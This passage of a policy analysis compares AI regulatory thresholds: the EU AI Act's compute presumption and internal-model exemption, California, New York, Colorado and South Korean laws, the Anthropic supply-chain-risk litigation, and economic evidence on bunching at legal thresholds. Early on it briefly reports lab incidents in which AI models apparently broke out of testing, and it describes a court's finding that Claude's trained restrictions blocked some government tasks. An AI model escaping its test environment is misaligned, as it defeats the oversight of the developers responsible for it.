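In the first four months, the Commission has used only the lowest layers of the pyramid, moving in the expected order from informal contact to formal questions. It is too early to say whether it will move to higher layers when a company resists. Several civil society groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell have doubts. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they ask EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want officials to be able to verify what providers declare about compute and test results.

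### Models that stay inside the company

The same incidents exposed a possible gap unrelated to the compute figure. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company puts them on the market. Both incidents happened during testing. In the Hugging Face case, an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) therefore raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

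There are good arguments for and against applying Article 55 to a model that has not been released. The article requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and a duty that began only at launch would come too late for a model that can break out of a laboratory. Sources cited by The Next Web say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a pure research model may not be a general-purpose model in the legal sense, however large it is.

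Whether the rules apply may depend on what else the company does with the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies them to models used for internal processes that are essential for a product or service offered to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If OpenAI's research model also helped to run or improve its commercial service, the Commission could try to apply the rules on that basis. If researchers only experimented with it, the Commission would find the exemption harder to overcome. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because they never release it. That seems right, but no court has yet decided how far the exemption goes.

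If the exemption does apply, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP falls outside the rules while the 120-billion-parameter product is covered by them. This gap comes from a yes/no test of whether the company has placed the model on the market, so raising or lowering the compute threshold would not close it.

### Is compute still a good first filter?

In 2024, Heim and Koessler made the most careful case for compute thresholds. They argued that more compute generally makes a model more capable, and that greater capability brings greater risk. A developer can calculate compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts, which is impossible for test results or the number of users. A developer who uses less compute to evade the threshold usually has to settle for a weaker model. Because compute costs money, the threshold spares small companies.

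But they called compute a "crude proxy" for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, which should then determine the safeguards a model needs. Precautionary safeguards based on compute alone should be removable if they prove unnecessary. They thought the AI Act mostly followed this design, and its text supports this view, since a provider above the threshold must look for risks and address those it finds, and may contest the classification.

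Some of the facts behind their case have since changed. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier in late 2023 would, three years later, cover models trained with as little as about one sixty-fourth of the compute of the largest. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute of published models, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The presumption was meant to identify the most advanced models, but it now also covers many that are well behind them. Their providers could fairly claim to be the exceptions for which Article 52 allows a rebuttal, but with so many exceptions, officials would have to decide more cases individually.

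The threshold also misses capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The formula puts the training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available, on many mathematics and programming tests. Heim and Koessler had expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually. R1 suggests that a new training method can also weaken it quickly.

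That new way was large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. It takes place after pre-training, which undermines part of Heim and Koessler's case for counting pre-training alone. They gave that advice partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew. By July 2025, the American company xAI was saying that it had used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model. Leaving out the reinforcement learning would roughly halve the compute counted, and could keep a model below the threshold when it belongs above it. EU legislators were therefore wise to count all the compute used before release.

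Another of their objections has held up better. The research linking compute to capability measured pre-training, and no one had shown that a fine-tuning operation adds as much capability as a pre-training one. They cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Even at the low end of that range, good post-training could make the 70-billion-parameter model perform like one trained with 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the threshold, while barely changing its official compute figure.

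Compute used to run a model after release does not count toward the threshold. Many models now give better answers when they can work on a problem for longer, which requires no further training. The model's classification stays the same whether it works on each task for a second or a day. No method of measuring training compute can fix this, because running a model is not training it.

Compute is therefore still a useful trigger for reviewing a model, because it is the only figure available before the model exists, but it has become a poor guide to which models most need review. The Act can still work as long as the Commission uses its other tests to designate dangerous models below the threshold and gives fair consideration to providers' rebuttals for harmless models above it.

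### The dispute over raising the threshold

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and proposed a rebuttal mechanism, presumably broader than the one in Article 52.

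The two governments' reason is an example of the pressure that leads to narrowing. The experts can base their case on the proxy alone, since a compute threshold chosen in 2023 no longer identifies the most advanced models. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure American rules have used, would exempt the 120-billion-parameter model from the extra duties. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would then need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross the threshold.

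As Heim and Koessler point out, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, which favours a lower threshold. A higher one makes sense if experience shows that models just above the current threshold are fairly harmless, or if so many small companies cross it that supervision becomes too costly. Because these considerations conflict, no formula can set the threshold. Erben and colleagues sensibly propose regular reviews with help from expert groups.

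Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators too. A delegated act needs no new legislation, although Parliament or the Council can object to it. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, but had not committed to one by April 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a new figure since then.

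If the Commission only raised the compute threshold, providers of weak and capable models alike would be freed from the duties, and the Commission would have to bring the capable models back in by designation. Adding a capability test would work better, because providers of weak models above the threshold could leave the class more easily, and providers of strong models below it would know that their models belong in it. Until then, the current threshold errs on the side of caution. A provider whose model is wrongly included has to do some testing and paperwork and can contest the classification, whereas a dangerous model that is wrongly left out may go unexamined until something goes wrong.

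Outsiders can't yet check how often either mistake occurs. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but claims that it has published a first list are unconfirmed. Without a list, the public does not know which models are classified as having systemic risk, whether any provider has rebutted the presumption, or whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold.

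## How do American and South Korean laws use thresholds?

California, New York and South Korea have all adopted a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Colorado and South Korea also regulate AI by use, much as the EU's high-risk list does. The consequences differ more than the triggers. A company above a threshold may have to publish a report, or it may lose the US military as a customer.

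### California's veto and second attempt

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would also have covered altered versions of those models if the changes cost $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass-casualty attacks, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. They would also have had to be able to turn off the models they controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported.

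Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he questioned whether the cost and computation behind a model should decide if the state regulates it. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

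Newsom objected first that the bill left a gap, and second that it over-responded. The gap was real, but his veto meant that the bill's duties applied to neither small nor large models. His second objection is weaker, because a general-purpose model's basic and dangerous functions come in the same product.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same figure, 10^26. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

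Three imaginary companies show how the two tests combine:

| | $300 million revenue, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $600 million revenue, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $600 million revenue, 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report on each new model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reporting critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing and following a plan for catastrophic risks | No | Yes | No |
| Assessing catastrophic risks and disclosing the results | No | Yes | No |
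| Civil penalties under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

The report on a new model covers basic details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers must publish the report on their websites, whereas the EU requires similar disclosures to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The plan that large developers publish deals with "catastrophic risk", which *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

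The second test replaces one large jump in obligations with two smaller ones. A start-up that crosses the compute threshold must begin publishing and reporting, but it doesn't have to build a full risk programme until its revenue grows. However, revenue shows what a company can afford, and a start-up with wealthy investors and few customers could train a model as dangerous as any competitor's.

SB 53 is also very flexible about what large developers must do. Each developer writes its own plan, and the state can penalise it for breaking that plan. A vague plan is therefore harder to break than a precise one. But the law's threshold is more rigid than the EU's. A developer above 10^26 operations cannot gain an exemption by arguing that its model is harmless, and no Californian official can extend the law to a dangerous model below the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend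 updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Newsom's complaint about small models applies to SB 53 as much as it did to SB 1047. The main change was in the consequence of meeting the threshold, since SB 53 requires disclosure and contains no power to keep a model off the market. This suggests that he objected less to the threshold than to the consequence. Other explanations are possible, since he had also asked experts for advice between the two bills, and opinion in the industry and the legislature may have shifted.

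### New York's RAISE Act

New York took a similar path in a few months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The version she signed applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul wrote in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

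She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks SB 53. Legislators replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

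The change to a revenue test matters most for companies that spend heavily before they earn anything. A laboratory that spent $1 billion of its investors' money on training would have had all the duties of a large developer under the December text, but under the amended text it has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

New York's law is nevertheless easier to adjust than California's, because the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules as well as enforce them. The department, which already regulates banks and insurers, could spell out duties that the legislature left general, without waiting for another bill.

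### Colorado's heavy package

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" about someone or were a substantial factor in one. These included decisions on jobs, education, housing, health care, loans and insurance. The definition used no numerical threshold. The CV-ranking tool would have qualified, and a tool for a narrow procedural task could have been exempt, much as in the EU.

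Makers of high-risk systems and businesses using them would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. An employer using a tool to rank applicants would have needed a risk management programme and yearly impact assessments. It would also have had to tell them about the tool and let them appeal a rejection. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could have avoided some of these duties if they did not train the tool on their own data.

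Colorado's AI law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed. Legislators instead moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit then challenged the law, and Colorado's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

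On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions and requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although the firm warned in May that a legal challenge by xAI might delay it. The new law drops the impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

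Ordinary discrimination law still bars Colorado employers from rejecting applicants because of their race, whatever software they use. But employers no longer have to look for bias before anyone complains, and rejected applicants rarely have the data to find it.

The new law cut the duties more than it narrowed the category of covered systems. Morrison Foerster (2026) thinks it still applies broadly to AI used in consequential decisions. If a recruiter relies on a score when choosing whom to interview, the score probably materially influences the decision, so the law would still cover the ranking tool.

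Colorado offers better evidence than the EU that the weight of the package caused the retreat. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new law to concerns about overregulation, which led to a bipartisan committee whose recommendations the legislature adopted. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many technology companies had worried that the old requirements would drive businesses away from the state. Even Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored the original law, told CBS News (2026) that it was "pretty aggressive". The court order and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws also added pressure, so the weight of the package was not the only cause.

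Colorado's legislators removed the impact assessment requirement for every use, though they could have kept it for the most dangerous ones, such as decisions about medical treatment. The new law is milder than the old one but hardly more graduated.

### South Korea's lenient start

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act regulates "high-impact" AI, "high-performance" AI, and transparency for generative AI, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026).

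High-impact AI is South Korea's counterpart to the EU's high-risk class. It covers systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas, including health care, energy, hiring and lending. The ranking tool would very likely qualify. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, a business can judge for itself whether its system qualifies or ask the government.

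In South Korea, a company that provides high-impact AI must be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, have a plan for protecting users, arrange for human oversight, and document its safety measures. But Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the company need only "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Colorado's legislators removed impact assessments instead of keeping them as a softer duty like this one.

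The high-performance class covers systems above a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Companies must assess and reduce the risks of these systems throughout their life and be ready to respond to safety incidents. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall into both classes, in which case both sets of duties apply. A system in neither class may still need a label if it generates text or images. Korean data protection law also gives people rights over decisions made entirely by machines, whatever class the system is in.

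South Korea's sanctions are mild, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, according to Park (2026), or about $20,000. The EU's maximum for breaching high-risk duties is several hundred times as high. A Korean company that neglects most of its high-impact duties would first receive an order to correct the problem, and would risk a fine only if it ignored that order. This sequence is a short version of the enforcement pyramid, but the fine at the top is too small to matter to a large company.

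Even these sanctions are on hold. In December 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). A month later it announced a grace period of at least one year for fines and fact-finding investigations (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*).

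IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical article written before the law took effect, accuses the government of delaying the Act's consequences and minimising its reach. It quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". That is a fair description of enforcement for now, but Korean companies, unlike European ones, already have the duties, and officials can start fining them without a new law. However, a regulator that pauses investigations learns little about who is complying, and may be poorly prepared when the grace period ends.

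The Korean case also shows that postponing a law's enforcement doesn't always mean the law was too severe. A $20,000 fine is unlikely to have frightened the industry or the ministry. The government wanted to promote the growth of Korean AI and give companies time to prepare, and it would probably have been lenient at first whatever the penalty.

### A designation that excludes a company

In the laws above, a company that crosses the threshold takes on duties but keeps its customers. By contrast, when the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) designates a supplier a "supply chain risk", it shuts that supplier out of part of the market.

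The Department applied this label to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in March 2026. It had wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, but it refused. He had said that if it did, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

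On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation followed within days. It rested on two statutes with similar wording, and the courts have since reached opposite results on them:

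| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Milder measures | The Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
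| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Exclusion lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

#### The duty to consider milder measures

Before using section 3252, the Secretary must take three steps:

1. Consult procurement or other relevant officials.
2. Determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".
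3. Notify the responsible committees of Congress, and explain to them which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not do.

These steps require the Secretary to rule out milder measures before excluding a contractor, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Even when exclusion is justified, Section 3252 covers only sensitive national security systems and gives the Secretary no power over other agencies or a contractor's unrelated business.

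Judge Rita Lin found in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Hegseth had not properly taken the second and third steps. He had written that milder measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and also lacked this discussion. The government's lawyer had already conceded the point about the letters at a hearing, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

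The government argued that these errors were harmless and that judges should defer to the Department's predictions about security. Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that officials had considered less restrictive means, but he didn't say which. The government also argued that the Department's ordinary purchasing powers would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, when its models might reach the military inside another company's product.

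That was the government's best answer, since an agency that stops buying directly from a company may still receive its software through others. But the memorandum behind the designation never mentioned the problem. Lin observed that the ordinary rules on excluding contractors already appear to restrict subcontracts. Nobody disputed that the Department could choose another supplier, and Lin noted that Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

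#### Two readings of the risk

The larger dispute was over the trigger. The government said Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto", and the company's hostile tone in the press made it hard to trust Anthropic not to tamper with its models. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses.

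Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding all commercial activity with the company.

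In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit took a different view of the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A recent dispute about a military operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The majority concluded that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

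CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade association, reports that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deception. She also argued that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department considers unreasonable.

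The difference in wording explains part of the conflict. It is hard to call a supplier an "adversary" just for bargaining openly, whereas "any person" includes every supplier. There is still a good argument for Henderson's reading, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage. The judges also stressed different facts, with Lin looking mainly at what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery and Katsas at what it had built into the model beforehand.

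The courts responded differently to severe consequences in these two cases. In the tobacco case, the Supreme Court narrowed a category because its consequence seemed intolerable. The D.C. Circuit read the category broadly even though the consequence was exclusion, partly because it believed courts should defer to the executive on national security. When it refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

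The exclusion under section 4713 therefore stands for now, although Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

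The exclusion may have effects beyond its legal scope. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping may be simpler for a contractor than working out which of its systems the exclusion covers.

The statutes gave Hegseth options short of excluding the company. He could buy from a competitor, and section 4713 let him specify which kinds of procurement action he was authorising. Before the designation, however, he had threatened either to ban the company as a danger or to treat it as essential and compel it to work for the military. Any loss of milder measures in this case came from his decision, and Congress's safeguard depended on how willing a court was to demand reasons.

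### Triggers, consequences and flexibility compared

| Law and status | Trigger | Consequence | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | Precautions, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk | "Reasonable" care, but no lighter level of duties |
| California SB 53, in force | 10^26 operations, then $500 million revenue | Disclosure and incident reports; a risk plan for large developers | Two levels; large developers write their own plans |
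| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same two tests as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with higher penalties for repeat violations | Two levels; a state agency can make rules |
| Colorado SB 24-205, never in effect | Substantial factor in a consequential decision | Reasonable care against discrimination, risk programmes, impact assessments | Some relief for small employers |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Material influence on a consequential decision | Transparency, documentation and consumer rights | One lighter package |
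| South Korea, high-impact AI, in force | Significant effect in a listed area | Explanation, user protection, oversight, documentation | Impact assessment is a soft duty; orders usually precede fines, which are on hold |
| South Korea, high-performance AI, in force | 10^26 FLOP | Risk management and incident response | Content of the safety measures depends on the risks; fines are on hold |
| US supply chain risk statutes, in force | An official's finding of risk | Exclusion from the procurement covered | Official must first find that no milder measure is reasonably available |

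## How do companies and officials behave near a legal threshold?

California's compute threshold and Colorado's "material influence" test both take the facts of a case as given, though the people who supply those facts often know where the line is. A company may stay below the line, or report that it has, and an official who wants a particular consequence may look for facts that trigger it. Mendeloff argued that severe consequences make agencies slow to write rules at all. Behavior in individual cases is easier to measure than this delay, because economists can count the cases on each side of a line.

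### Bunching

An unusual number of cases just on one side of a line is called bunching. Suppose a law imposes new duties on firms with 50 or more employees. Small firms are more common than large ones, so without the law the number of firms would fall smoothly with size. With the law, the figures might look like this:

| Employees | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms without the law | 106 | 102 | 98 | 94 | 90 | 86 |
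| Firms with the law | 106 | 150 | 66 | 80 | 88 | 86 |

There are 48 extra firms at 49 employees, and 48 are missing between 50 and 52.

This pattern can arise when owners weigh the profit from extra employees against the cost of the legal duties. Suppose each extra employee adds €2,000 a year to profits, and the duties that start at 50 employees cost €10,000 a year. An owner who wants 52 employees would gain €6,000 from the last three but lose €10,000, so she stops at 49. An owner who wants 60 would gain €22,000 from the last eleven, so she hires them all. The missing firms are therefore those that would have been slightly over the threshold, and the gap widens as the duties cost more.

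Readers cannot tell from the counts alone whether the extra firms stopped hiring or only reported 49 employees. Two groups of economists have disagreed about which happened in France.

### French firms with 49 employees

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. In those years, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, through which staff take part in company decisions, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It also had to form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. The number of firms dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% still had exactly 49 the next year, while only 4% of firms stayed at 47 and 2% at 52.

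The economists estimated the cost of the duties by assuming that firm sizes would otherwise follow a power law, a curve on which each doubling of size cuts the number of firms by the same proportion. The departure from that curve implied that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The economists put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, mainly through unemployment, because French wages do not fall easily. They estimated that the loss would be 1.3% if wages were fully flexible.

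Little of this cost comes from the jump at 50 workers. In the main estimate, hiring the 50th worker costs a firm about a fifth of one average salary, and each further worker adds 2.3% of a salary, so a firm with 100 workers pays about 1.4 salaries. Most of the burden therefore falls on larger firms, and it would remain if legislators smoothed out the jump.

The headcounts are also a problem because employers supply them. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, where errors can bring heavy fines, and the spike at 49 disappeared. About half of firms below the threshold declared fewer employees than they had, but the share rose to about 70% around it. Under-reporting by one employee jumped among firms with 50, and by two among firms with 51, which is hard to explain as careless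 counting.

In practice, a firm's duties depended on the number of employees it declared on its tax return. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49, but there was practically no jump at 50 actual employees. Firms faced no tax penalty for declaring a false headcount, and a union looking for firms without a works council usually had no other figure to use.

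Garicano and colleagues had tried payroll data too. The drop at 50 was fainter there, but their cost estimates barely changed, because these depend mainly on how few firms there are well above the threshold. This defends the estimates only partly, because if many firms with more than 50 employees never set up a works council, the shortage of larger firms can't be a reliable measure of what works councils cost. Askenazy and colleagues have better evidence on the spike itself, since they applied the same definition of size to both sources. They also found that firms that under-reported went on to grow about as much as the others, so the threshold seems to have deprived many employees of a works council without keeping their firms small.

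A compute threshold could fail in the same way if nobody checks developers' own figures.

### American banks below $10 billion

Supervisors examine banks' accounts closely, so misreporting is a less likely explanation for bunching among banks. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, set several thresholds based on a bank's total assets. Above $10 billion, a bank faces examinations by a consumer protection agency, a cap on the fees it earns from debit cards, and annual stress tests, in which it forecasts its losses in a recession.

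*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a Liberty Street Economics blog post by two employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares roughly five years before the Dodd-Frank Act with five years after. Among all quarterly observations of banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, the share below $10 billion rose from 48% before the Act to 77% after. It found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Banks just below $10 billion also became less likely to cross that line and stay above it for a year. The rate fell from 15% (25 of 167 cases) to 7% (16 of 217).

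*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) uses the bunching to estimate the cost of the rules. The duties at $10 billion were equivalent to a 0.41% tax on profits, and those at $50 billion added 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that is $4.16 million a year, enough to employ about 52 compliance officers. Estimates from surveys of banks are usually much higher, and the economists suspect that banks inflate them to lobby for lighter rules. Companies' own estimates of the cost of AI laws deserve similar caution.

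There is good evidence that the rules caused the bunching. Alvero and colleagues found no bunching at these thresholds before 2010, or at round numbers without legal significance, such as $20 billion. The bunching weakened after Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018. The result at $50 billion is less certain than the one at $10 billion, because few banks are that large and the New York Fed study had found no systematic evidence there. Some banks may also have been waiting to cross the threshold with one big merger, in which case the avoidance was temporary.

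The bank results suggest that even a modest cost can visibly change behaviour when it is imposed all at once. Whether that is bad depends on the purpose of the law. As Liberty Street Economics points out, if size itself is dangerous, a threshold that discourages growth may be working as intended. Similarly, a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold may have made a safer one, as long as compute is still a fair guide to capability.

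### Prosecutors and the 280-gram line

Officials can also bunch cases, and may do so on the severe side of the line. Under American federal law, trafficking more than a set quantity of a drug brings a mandatory minimum sentence. In 2010 Congress raised the quantity of crack cocaine that triggers a ten-year minimum from 50 grams to 280. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, used the change as a natural experiment. Many thresholds are round numbers, where cases gather anyway, but there was no reason for cases to gather at 280 grams before it became the threshold.

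Among 50,273 crack cases sentenced between 1999 and 2015, the share recorded at 280 to 290 grams rose from about 0.5% before the change to 3.8% after it. This increase represents roughly 300 additional defendants out of the 9,020 sentenced in the later period. The share rose by 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 points for white defendants.

Prosecutors have some influence over the recorded quantity because it isn't limited to the drugs that police seize. They can rely on informants' testimony about past sales, and a court may attribute a whole group's sales to each member of a conspiracy. Tuttle examined drug-use surveys, police seizures and state court records, and found no change in the behavior of offenders or police that matched the bunching. The bunching did appear in prosecutors' case files, and about 30% of prosecutors accounted for it.

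Tuttle estimates that a fall in cases between 50 and 280 grams accounts for 80% of the increase at 280 grams, which points to prosecutors moving quantities up. An earlier researcher had suggested leniency instead, with prosecutors and defendants bargaining larger quantities down to 280 grams, but then the extra cases should have come from above that line. The margin of error on Tuttle's estimate is wide, from 47.5% to 113.8%, so some bargaining down remains possible.

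The racial gap is also unlikely to be due to chance, although the later period included only 544 white defendants. When Tuttle randomly assigned white defendants to the 280-gram range at the rates observed for other defendants, only six of 500 trials produced a gap as large. Before 2010, the quantities recorded between 60 and 280 grams were nearly identical across the groups, so a real difference in drug dealing is an unlikely cause. The evidence for racial prejudice is more indirect. The gap was larger in states where people searched Google for a racial slur more often, but this correlation across states doesn't establish any prosecutor's motive.

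The 2010 reform still shortened sentences overall, though the bunching reduced its effect. In June 2013 the Supreme Court made mandatory minimums harder to trigger by requiring stronger proof of the quantity and having the jury decide it in cases that go to trial. The share of cases at 280 to 290 grams in prosecutors' files then fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016.

Ayres and Braithwaite's juries refused to convict when they thought the penalty excessive, whereas these prosecutors seem to have wanted a severe one, either for its own sake or as leverage in plea bargaining. A cliff can therefore distort classification in either direction, depending on the decision-maker's aims. European officials could be similarly tempted to classify an exempt hiring tool as high-risk when it seems to need human oversight, because they can require oversight only for high-risk systems. They will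 not decide such cases until the duties apply in December 2027. The 2013 ruling suggests that courts can limit this kind of distortion by requiring evidence for the classification.

### Employers who classify their own hiring tools

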